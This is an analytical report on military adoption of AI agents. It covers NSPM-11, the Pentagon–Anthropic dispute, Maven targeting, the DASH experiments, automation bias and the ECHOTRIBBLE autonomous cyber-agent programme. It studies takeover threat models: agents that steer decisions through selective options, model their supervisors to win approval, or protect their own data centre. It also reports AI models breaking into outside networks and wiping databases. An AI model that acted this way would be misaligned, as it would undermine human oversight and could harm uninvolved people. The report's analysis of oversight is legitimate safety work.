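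NSPM-11 directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models by default. If security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, they may customise one themselves or "develop AI technologies internally". The wording allows a government-trained frontier model but treats internal development as the exception.

Open-source models deserve more attention than they usually get, because they give a military control over every step after the original training. Once an agency has downloaded a model, it can retrain it, strip out its refusals and run as many copies as its computers allow, without the developer knowing. If the agency instead uses a commercial model on a rented cloud, the laboratory can keep its safeguards running and may see some of what happens.

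NSPM-11 also requires that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each term. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An agent that hid its actions or evaded shutdown would fail both requirements. So the president's order, unlike Hegseth's memo, requires the properties whose absence makes takeover possible.

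It gives much less detail on how to show that a system has them. The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard test methods, which might stay secret, and agencies are to prioritise research on steerability and control. A test range for national security AI is planned if Congress funds it. The order doesn't require systems that fail the tests to stay off the network, or give an outside body the power to check. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights, and a similar criticism could apply to its treatment of control until the test methods appear.

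NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's approval. The rule is meant to keep a supplier from switching off a planning system in the middle of an operation. But a laboratory may be the first to discover a dangerous flaw in its model, and its quickest remedy would be to suspend the model or release a fix. It would need the government's approval to do either, and the government can decide well only if someone there understands what the laboratory has found.

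The clause is also in some tension with OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over its safeguards, because a classifier that blocks a request prevents use in a small way. OpenAI's contract predates NSPM-11, and how the two fit together is not public.

### Who could train a frontier model

The first reason to doubt that a military would build its own frontier model is money. The four contracts of July 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million over two years, or $400 million a year. In his memo, Hegseth cites the "hundreds of billions" that private companies are investing in American AI, and plans to use that investment instead of matching it. If private investment were only $200 billion a year, the contracts at their ceiling would equal 0.2 percent of it.

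The comparison is rough because most of the private money pays for data centres that serve ordinary customers, and the military has since signed other deals that bring its total above $400 million. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) notes that officials did not disclose the value of the classified agreements. Even if the comparison were off by a factor of ten, the Pentagon would still be a modest customer.

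The Pentagon is a small customer for general models by choice, since Congress could fund a frontier model. Defence leaders sought $961.6 billion for 2026, according to WinBuzzer, including $33.7 billion for science, technology and autonomous systems. The $54 billion request for the drone warfare group shows how much the Pentagon will ask for when something is a high priority.

Chips and people would be harder to find. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a shortage of advanced chips that is especially severe at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which did not set aside enough money in past years for buildings that can house current hardware. They run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud. The government already has trouble finding the capacity to run other developers' models, so it is not close to training a better one. It would also have to hire researchers whom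 the laboratories pay very well, and NSPM-11's special pay authorities are unlikely to close the pay gap.

The laboratories are ahead in time as well as money. They use and test a finished model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, if they release it at all. The 30-day period in Hegseth's memo starts only at public release. METR's review, which found a small rogue deployment plausible, covered models the companies were using internally. A system with Carlsmith's three properties would therefore probably exist inside a laboratory before any armed force had a copy.

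Problems with general models have appeared first at commercial AI developers. According to The Intercept, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing. No military was involved, and the incidents did not result from a military exemption.

Two things weaken this argument. Laboratories give the military some advance notice by briefing officials on what they expect their next models to do, and a government could press for early access to the models themselves. Early access also matters less if the danger depends on what a model is permitted to do. A model that does no harm as a public chatbot could do a lot more with a login to the systems that assign units and move supplies, even if the military got it six months after the public.

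### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first laboratory to deal with "any lawful use" in practice. Its model Claude was already on classified networks, inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, Hegseth's memo conflicted with the terms of that arrangement. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

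On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept an "all lawful uses" term within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the later court opinion. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Officials had never used such a label against an American company in this kind of dispute, and it threatened Anthropic's business with every defence contractor.

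Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated basic rights. Hegseth's side argued that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and that a model with built-in limits might fail them when they needed it. Neither side treated takeover as the issue. Anthropic's bans on these two uses would not have stopped a headquarters from giving an agent broad permissions, and Claude was already proposing targets in Iran without violating either ban.

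OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Hegseth's ultimatum expired. OpenAI says the agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but the contract allows "all lawful purposes". The weapons clause forbids independent control of weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause by itself forbids rather little.

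OpenAI relies more on the rule that its models stay in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. This is convincing for a drone that loses its radio link, but less so for software in a data centre that assigns targets to a whole fleet, which CSIS thinks the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon can already cover. OpenAI also says the contract applies today's laws and policies even if they later change, so a looser directive would not loosen its terms.

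Hegseth had made the designation under two laws. Anthropic sued, and the courts split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of the laws as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban and an order that stopped military contractors from doing any business with the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the ruling still lets the Pentagon reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes.

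On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Seventeen former US officials from both parties then backed Anthropic's request for a new hearing. In October Vincent reported their warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case. The court had not yet decided whether to do so.

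The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts to rule. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off them and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier. Replacing a supplier built into targeting software took roughly half a year, in the middle of a war. That is slow for fixing an urgent safety problem, but quick enough to disappoint a laboratory that hoped its refusal would change what the military does. Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model.

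The safety and military reasons for using several suppliers are mostly the same. If every headquarters ran agents on one model, a hidden flaw in it would affect all of them at once. Using several suppliers reduces that risk unless their models share the flaw, which they might because laboratories use similar training methods. It also gives militaries more models to test, each with a new version every few months.

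The dispute also hints at how other suppliers will behave. Laboratories now know that holding out on usage limits can cost them billions of dollars in lost business, as Anthropic says the label has cost it, and that rivals will step in within days. But companies can apparently still bargain if they do it quietly. The Philadelphia Inquirer described a later government contract that left out the "any lawful use" language and barred use of the model on Americans' data, and officials said the White House wanted it to be a pattern for other companies.

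### Could a government build its own?

This would change if a state decided to train a frontier model itself. The best-known American proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress. Its annual report recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or beats people at every kind of mental work. Even this proposal relied on private firms, since the commission also wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

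Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal 2026 by telling the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must study how AI might develop towards general intelligence, draft policy for adopting and controlling systems more advanced than today's, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. But the act gives it no laboratory and no money to train such systems. NSPM-11, a year and a half after the commission's report, put commercial models first.

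The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a government project to build general models. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers and the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The order calls for a platform that connects those computers to government data, trains models for scientific work and uses agents to test hypotheses. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed up as partners within weeks.

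Since then the mission has moved closer to the military. In his memo, Hegseth promises to support and use its platform, and NSPM-11 directs the energy secretary to develop ways to apply AI to national security missions through it, again with private partners. A model that designs materials or predicts plasma behaviour is not a general agent. But agents that plan and run experiments need broad abilities, so a science programme could become hard to distinguish from a general one, particularly if commercial frontier models do the planning.

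Military interest has shifted since 2020, when the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, surveyed projects around the world whose stated aim was general AI. It found 72 active projects in 37 countries, and only a small minority had identifiable military ties. The survey counted connections such as defence funding as ties, so armed forces did not necessarily run even these projects.

The survey is out of date on military ties. It listed OpenAI and Google's DeepMind as civilian projects. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a similar pledge in 2025. Both companies now work on classified networks, and Anthropic and xAI, which did not exist in 2020, have signed the same kind of contract. A survey today would find military ties at most of the leading American projects, but it would still find that companies do the training.

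The best early sign of a change in where militaries get general models would be the construction of government computing centres. NSPM-11 orders a plan for secure centres that can support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". These could run models that agencies have bought, which would ease the computing shortage, but they could also train new ones. The military exemption would then cover training as well, and no civilian regulator would see the model at any stage.

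## AI agents in military command

Headquarters are among the first places to use a general model once it reaches a classified network. A commander's staff collects reports, works out what is happening, drafts plans, sends orders and checks the results. Most of this is reading, writing and arithmetic under time pressure, which suits a language model. This work also decides where an army goes and what it attacks. Headquarters are therefore a good place to examine the second of the five questions, whether militaries run general models as agents with wide permissions.

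### From sensor data to orders

The Pentagon's main command software is the Maven Smart System, the Palantir product through which the military used Claude in the war with Iran. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to troops. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* pieces together how the software works from demonstrations, company documents and interviews.

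A headquarters hunting for mobile missile launchers starts with sensor data, such as drone video, satellite pictures, radar returns and intercepted signals. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024. Analysts used to gather this material from systems that did not connect, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, estimated that they spent 97 percent of their time collecting the data and 3 percent analysing it.

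The software then builds a live map of friendly and enemy forces. Computer-vision models, which are narrow systems, draw a yellow box around anything in the video that looks like a launcher. In one Army corps, the whole staff sees such detections in real time, and an artillery intelligence officer and imagery analysts check them against a list of the highest-priority targets, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*.

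The next step is to draw up courses of action, the military's term for candidate plans that specify which forces would do what, and when. For a single launcher, Maven proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and an officer can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. For a larger problem, such as moving aircraft off a damaged base, a language model can draft several plans.

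*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how, after an officer chooses an option, the software passes the request through the chain of command for approval. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch drone or satellite feeds to see its effect. That assessment goes back into the data, and the cycle starts again.

Computer vision took over the staff work of looking at pictures. An agent takes over much of the work that follows. It can notice a new detection, look up what is nearby, check which units have fuel and write the options. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, staff officers used to do this by hand, moving detections between eight or nine systems. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends, which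 intelligence officers have traditionally judged without a machine.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps did this with about 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000.

Corbett (2026) writes in *AGAMOTTO* that current command platforms lack built-in simulation for exploring courses of action during a live operation. Corbett is developing a tool for this at the US Military Academy. For now, officers mostly have to judge a proposed plan by thinking it through, which takes time.

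### Maven and the Agent Network

Maven makes recommendations, and in the Pentagon's public demonstrations a person selects the target, picks the weapon and orders the strike. An American admiral said during the Iran war that people always make the final decision on whether to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

The recommendations come quickly, though. According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what had been possible before. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, and a rise in users from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. The Pentagon has decided to make Maven a formal programme with its own budget line.

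Maven also lets its users build their own applications and agents. Its Agent Studio tool provides assistants that can access an organisation's information and software, and another tool lets people without programming skills build functions on top of a language model. The U.S. Army's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* describes a course whose graduates should all be able to build applications and agents for their units. Maven's targeting screen only makes recommendations, but some of what a hundred thousand users add to the system may do more than that.

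The Agent Network is the more ambitious project. It is one of the seven in Hegseth's January memo, and CDAO describes its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The Pentagon launched the network on 25 June 2026 with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir supplies the foundation, and a smaller company, Lumbra, supplies software that coordinates agents.

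The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into recommended options for commanders "within seconds". The department states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

The phrase "kill chain execution" is harder to reconcile with a purely advisory role. Some steps in a kill chain are harmless to automate, such as sending a drone back for a second look, and the project's scope allows agents to take them. Even an agent that only lists options selects which of the day's events become options.

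Some outsiders doubt the agents are ready. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that language models cannot reliably do tasks that need more computation than they perform while writing an answer. An agent can get around this by handing hard calculations to ordinary software, so the limit probably matters less for command agents than Sikka suggests. Illia Pashkov, who runs SINT Labs, worries more about supervision. Pashkov pointed to a firm whose agent had wiped a live database, and said the danger was a confident agent running without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

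### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published some figures comparing such tools with people. They come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments it ran in Las Vegas in 2025. Six companies and one Air Force team built tools for the second and third rounds.

The second round, in July, covered only the choice of weapon for a target the crew had already identified. The developers watched crews do this without help, built their tools in two weeks, and then compared people working with and without the tools. In the third round, in September, participants had to produce whole courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to solve problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

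| | Second round (July 2025) | Third round (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon to a target | Plan a full course of action |
| Time, machines | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time, people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Options | 10 from machines, 3 from people | More from machines |
| Valid options, machines | On par with people; 70% in one case | 97% for the best tool |
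| Valid options, people | On par with machines | 48% |

The officers involved gave quite different accounts of the second round. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the machines produced 30 times as many options as people, with equal accuracy. It adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised validity from 70 percent to more than 90. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that the machines produced ten options to people's three, and that the machines' options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For instance, a tool might choose an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day. He thought that a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

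The third round produced the more striking result, 97 percent against 48, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, has qualified it considerably. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), he explained that the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them work outside their usual training. One participant had two years' service and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents shortly beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered them under pressure, while the best tools retained every figure. The company behind the 97 percent tool had also cleaned and reformatted all the data in advance.

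The comparison also has a selection effect, because the 97 percent is for the best of several tools and the 48 percent is for people in general. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives no figure for the other tools. It also reports that organisers added the weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it, so the experiment did not really retest the weakness the general had noticed. One Air Force lieutenant called some of the machines' answers "about 80% solutions", good as a starting point.

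Even so, no plausible correction would eliminate the difference in speed, since 16 minutes is 120 times as long as eight seconds. Ohlund thought none of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of the Air Force's 13 steps for making an executable plan. If machines speed up that step alone, options will pile up at the next one.

### Supervision under load

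Suppose an agent sends a headquarters 200 proposals an hour, and a careful review of each takes three minutes. The officer has to look at the image, check what else is near the target, see how old the information is and sometimes call someone. Reviewing every proposal this carefully would take ten officers working full time, and a single officer would have only 18 seconds for each.

Ten officers is a minimum, because proposals arrive in bursts and ten officers with no slack would never clear a backlog. The headquarters would need thirty to run day and night in eight-hour shifts.

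In eighteen seconds, an officer can read a location and glance at a picture, but can't find out whether a building the database lists as a barracks still is one. If the agent were as good as the best DASH tool, six of the 200 proposals would be bad, compared with sixty at 70 percent validity. The first case may be more treacherous, because an officer who approved everything would be right 97 percent of the time and would have little reason to stay suspicious.

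Probasco reports that Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At three minutes per decision, that would take 50 officers. If all 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps' cell did nothing but review, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

The strikes on Iran were slower than that. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, which two or three officers could review if each target took three minutes. The average over the 38 days was about 14 an hour, which one officer could review at the same pace. The strike totals don't show whether people had enough time to check, because they leave out the proposals that officers rejected, and three minutes may be far too short for a target in a city.

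### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 trusted the system's incorrect identification of the plane. People also make the opposite mistake. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew, under stress, rejected the identification.

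Few experiments have tested military personnel. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet saw ten partly hidden images of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, and the cadet could keep the first answer or switch.

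The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from an earlier run of the same experiment, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) conducted with 9,000 adults in nine countries and reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Among all 9,000, people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

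The cadets switched less often than the public. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public in their summary statistics, and 6.5 and 11.6 percent where they compare the conditions. The two pairs presumably count the rounds differently, but the ratio is similar in both. The cadets also responded to the description of the adviser, switching in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. The public's rates were nearly the same in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to bias and better at matching their trust to a system's reliability.

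The cadets' lower switching rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may partly reflect their greater skill at the task. In the practice rounds, without time pressure, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 percent, close to chance with two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' response to the testing label is harder to explain away. It is also the more useful result, because a headquarters can tell its officers how well it has tested an agent.

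Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also asked for ten judgments with no lives at stake, conditions unlike those of an officer who has handled 1,600 proposals by the end of a shift. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, which suggests that people supervising a very reliable agent would be especially prone to them.

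In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system and followed it most when they had the least time. They did not accept its errors more often under time pressure, but the system made few errors, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect. Even with the system's help, people did worse than the system alone. This result does not by itself justify removing human checks on command agents, because those checks have to do more than raise average accuracy. They also have to catch failures that no accuracy test measured, including misalignment.

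Fatigue can weaken that check. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment on spotting undersea threats in which tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

People also seem to prefer systems that require less work from them. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants worked with drones that gave different levels of help in identifying targets. They performed better and felt less stress when the drone classified the target and they only had to consent or veto. When the drone only gave advice, they still had to study every picture themselves, and one complained that it "still feels like manual". Some disliked the veto mode because they felt they had lost control, but a busy headquarters would have an obvious reason to choose it anyway.

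### How close a command agent comes to strategic awareness

Carlsmith thinks takeover requires three properties. A command agent would get one of them, advanced capability, from its underlying model. The other two, agentic planning and strategic awareness, depend more on the job the headquarters gives it.

An agent that turns each new detection into a list of strike options barely needs to plan, but an agent that plans a campaign well would choose early actions for their late effects. To attack across a river in week six, for example, a force has to move fuel forward in week two and accept that the enemy may notice. Choosing actions this way is agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense. The agent would only partly meet Carlsmith's later condition, that it must care about outcomes far enough ahead. It can work towards week six because the task requires it, without caring about anything after the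 campaign.

The agent's strategic awareness would grow with the data it could see. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center describes a hypothetical planning agent that understands geopolitical trends and national policies and knows the limits of the armed forces in every domain. Maven is gradually assembling the military data for such an agent. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), the Pentagon is working to add the readiness and location of forces, supply chains, budgets and simulation. The war with Iran had shown that it needed to plan using a 90-day picture of its munitions. An agent with access to all this would know at least as much about its own side as about the enemy.

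To plan well, a military AI agent would need a model of its own chain of command. A plan that needs a general's signature takes longer than one a colonel can approve, so a good planner works out who must sign what. An agent could learn from records of past decisions which options a particular commander tends to reject. That would make its drafts more useful, but it would also give the agent a model of its supervisors and of how to win their agreement.

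The agent might even have to make plans that affect whether it keeps running. Suppose a headquarters asks it to divide air-defence batteries among forty sites, one of which is the data centre where the agent runs. A sound plan could well protect the data centre. Nobody could tell from the plan whether the agent ranked the site highly because the headquarters depends on it or because the agent was protecting itself.

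An agent's permissions limit how it can act on what it works out. Probasco notes that Maven can restrict data and change the interface based on a user's role or clearance. A headquarters could treat an agent the same way, giving it an account that reads supply data and writes only to a drafts folder. Such an agent might be strategically aware and still have no way to seek power that works better for it than doing its job, because a person would have to approve any further access. Its advisory status protects the headquarters for the same reason, provided that the person gives each decision some thought before agreeing.

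### Advice that nobody has time to check

*Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the peace research group Project Ploughshares, warns of agents that make battlefield decisions and need people "only for a final approval". It questions whether control is meaningful when operators approve a neural network's decision without being able to follow its reasoning. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* raises a similar worry, arguing that the main danger of military AI is people's over-reliance on it and that growing autonomy matters less.

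The officer with 18 seconds per proposal shows how advice could turn into control. The agent has already picked 200 proposals out of perhaps thousands of detections, and the officer will approve most of them and never see the options the agent left out. A misaligned agent could influence a campaign for weeks through its rankings and omissions, without sending an order.

Commanders do not have to accept 200 proposals an hour. They can ask for only the twenty most urgent, confine the agent to vehicles in open country, or assign more reviewers. They can also check a random sample, since one officer can properly review twenty of the 200 in an hour. Sampling would let some bad proposals through, so it suits low-risk decisions better than strikes, but over a few shifts it would show whether the agent's work was getting worse.

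Lavender is an Israeli system that generated lists of suspected militants in Gaza. Early reports suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system was used according to the level of confidence human commanders had chosen to accept. If so, people controlled the most important setting, whether or not they chose it well.

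The reply is convincing in peacetime and in one-sided wars, where the attacker can choose the pace, but it is weaker when the enemy is also fast. A commander who slows the agent down gives up the advantage the Pentagon bought it for, and Stanley has called the old way of working "the most risky course of action". A headquarters that has gone from 2,000 staff to 20 also cannot return to manual work in the middle of a battle. Commanders also need a reason to slow down, and an agent that subtly steered the options it presented would not give them one.

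Takeover, though, would depend mainly on other approvals. To gain lasting power, an agent would need things like a new login, a connection to another network or the authority to send orders itself. Administrators and security officials handle these requests, not the officer reviewing targets. They receive far fewer of them and do not have to decide each one in 18 seconds. Overloaded target review therefore mainly risks wrongful strikes and escalation, and it contributes to takeover risk only if the same haste spreads to decisions about access.

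Stanley said that permission to test and operate software on the Pentagon's networks is a bottleneck that is very hard to get around, and that it comes at the end of a process that can take 18 months. His office is trying out AI to speed up those approvals. Many Pentagon offices are also deploying their own agents. A Pentagon official who works on intelligence security told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

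## AI agents in military cyber operations

Unlike a planning agent, which can help a headquarters by giving advice, a hacking agent has to act, because its purpose is to spare people the work of operating inside someone else's computers. Cyber units break into enemy networks, disrupt them and defend their own, and software can do most of that without a vehicle or a warhead. These units therefore have stronger reasons than the rest of an armed force to want agents that are general and free to act alone. Directive 3000.09, which slows the adoption of such agents in weapons, does not apply to cyberspace capabilities.

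### Why hacking favours general agents

A cyber unit that wants to disrupt an enemy's air-defence network knows much less about its target than engineers building a radar-hunting drone know about the radar. It will learn most of what matters after it gets in, such as which machines are there, who uses them and how closely the defenders watch. A program written in advance for that network could fail because an administrator replaced a server the week before. Human hackers can change their plan based on what they find, and so can a general model. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* concludes that such a model, with ordinary security tools, can cover much of an advanced intrusion team's workload.

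Supervision can also expose a cyber operation, whereas in a headquarters a slow officer only causes delay. Hackers usually control their tools remotely, and defenders may notice any message between the two. If a person had to approve each of 200 steps, the tool would send 200 requests and receive 200 answers through the network where it was supposed to stay hidden. An agent that made its own decisions could send one report at the end, or none. Some military networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no outside connection, so the operator may be unable to reach the software at all.

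Speed also matters, because a defender who spots an intruder can disconnect a machine or cancel a login within minutes, and automated defences can do it faster. US Cyber Command, which directs the American military's hacking and network defence, gives speed as its reason for buying AI. In budget documents quoted in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026), it calls for tools that respond to threats "faster than human operators alone can achieve".

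Finally, agents are easier to multiply than drones, because each extra copy needs only computing time rather than a new airframe.

These pressures favour the abilities that Carlsmith associates with takeover. *SoK: Measuring What Matters for Closed-Loop Security Agents* (2025) reviewed agents built for security work and found that the five best all scored above average on planning and reasoning. Agents with many tools but little planning tended to get stuck. The reviewers assigned the scores themselves, and the finding is a correlation across published systems, not a controlled test. Still, a military that buys the most effective hacking agent will probably get one that plans well, whereas an army can improve a drone for years without adding planning or hacking ability. Hacking is also on Carlsmith's list of skills that bring power.

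### ECHOTRIBBLE

The clearest public example is an American programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's offensive and defensive cyber operations, sent documents about it to possible contractors. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reported on them in October. The Army wants tools "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats ...". According to a question-and-answer document for vendors, the programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and neutralising can mean disabling a threat temporarily or completely, or deleting it from the target.

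The software would work almost like a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. It would move from device to device until it found its target, report back as little as possible, hide any messages it sent and delete itself when finished, according to a summary of Biddle's article in Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026). The Army showed vendors a hypothetical case at an event in Georgia on 24 June. The software starts on one laptop, looks for other devices on its network, and builds a version of itself to suit each one, including an iPad, according to public slides described in Stanciuc's *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (2026).

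The Army's public event page states that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". Operators could set "predefined triggers" that determine what and where to attack, but the documents also call for "Self-Directed Behavior". People would therefore do most of their supervising before launch, like an officer who sends a drone to hunt radars in a ten-kilometre square. That boundary is easier to enforce than one in an unfamiliar network, where the agent itself may have to work out whether the next machine belongs to the enemy, to a hospital that shares the same provider, or to someone the operator hadn't considered.

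The programme is at an early stage. Companies submitted 65 white papers, five of them presented to an assessment team in early October, and the team picked one on 8 October without naming it publicly. The Army's slides scheduled delivery of a prototype for around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. But in mid-October the statement of work and the contract were still to come, so that date has probably slipped, and spring 2027 looks more likely.

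David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that "making autonomous AI systems with a mandate to 'neutralize threats' is incredibly dangerous". His opposition is to be expected, since he founded Evitable, an organisation that wants a moratorium on AI development. But he based his warning on past behaviour, saying that AI systems have already knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets. Others who are not campaigning for a moratorium raised similar concerns. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company and used to work on cybersecurity for the government, worried that if an enemy controlled its attacks through a hijacked American water utility, an agent might knock out the utility on the way to its target. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, said that current public AI lacks the knowledge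 of the world that tells a soldier when an action is a bad idea.

Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage. All three warnings concern agents that hit the wrong target, a more immediate and better-documented danger than takeover.

### Supervised agents and plans to loosen the rules

The agents the Army already uses work under much closer supervision. In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about a dozen people, to build agents for particular jobs such as analysing network data. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026), the team trains an agent, lets it operate in a sandbox (an isolated copy of a network), checks and retrains it, and only then lets it work on the Army's own network. By October the team had mapped out agents for every role in a Cyber Protection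 Team, a unit that defends networks.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads US Army Cyber Command, says that none of its AI agents "have strayed to this point". He also says that an agent finished in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop," Eubank said. Military personnel watch agents do routine tasks, and a governance board decides which of those tasks an agent may continue to do unsupervised.

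This is a sensible procedure, and it is more cautious than ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements. The two do not strictly conflict, since Eubank was talking about agents in use and ECHOTRIBBLE does not yet exist. But Eubank expects the caution to be temporary, and asked how the command could "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". A board that judges agents on routine tasks will not learn much about how they behave when a defender is hunting them or when they could take a shortcut through a forbidden system.

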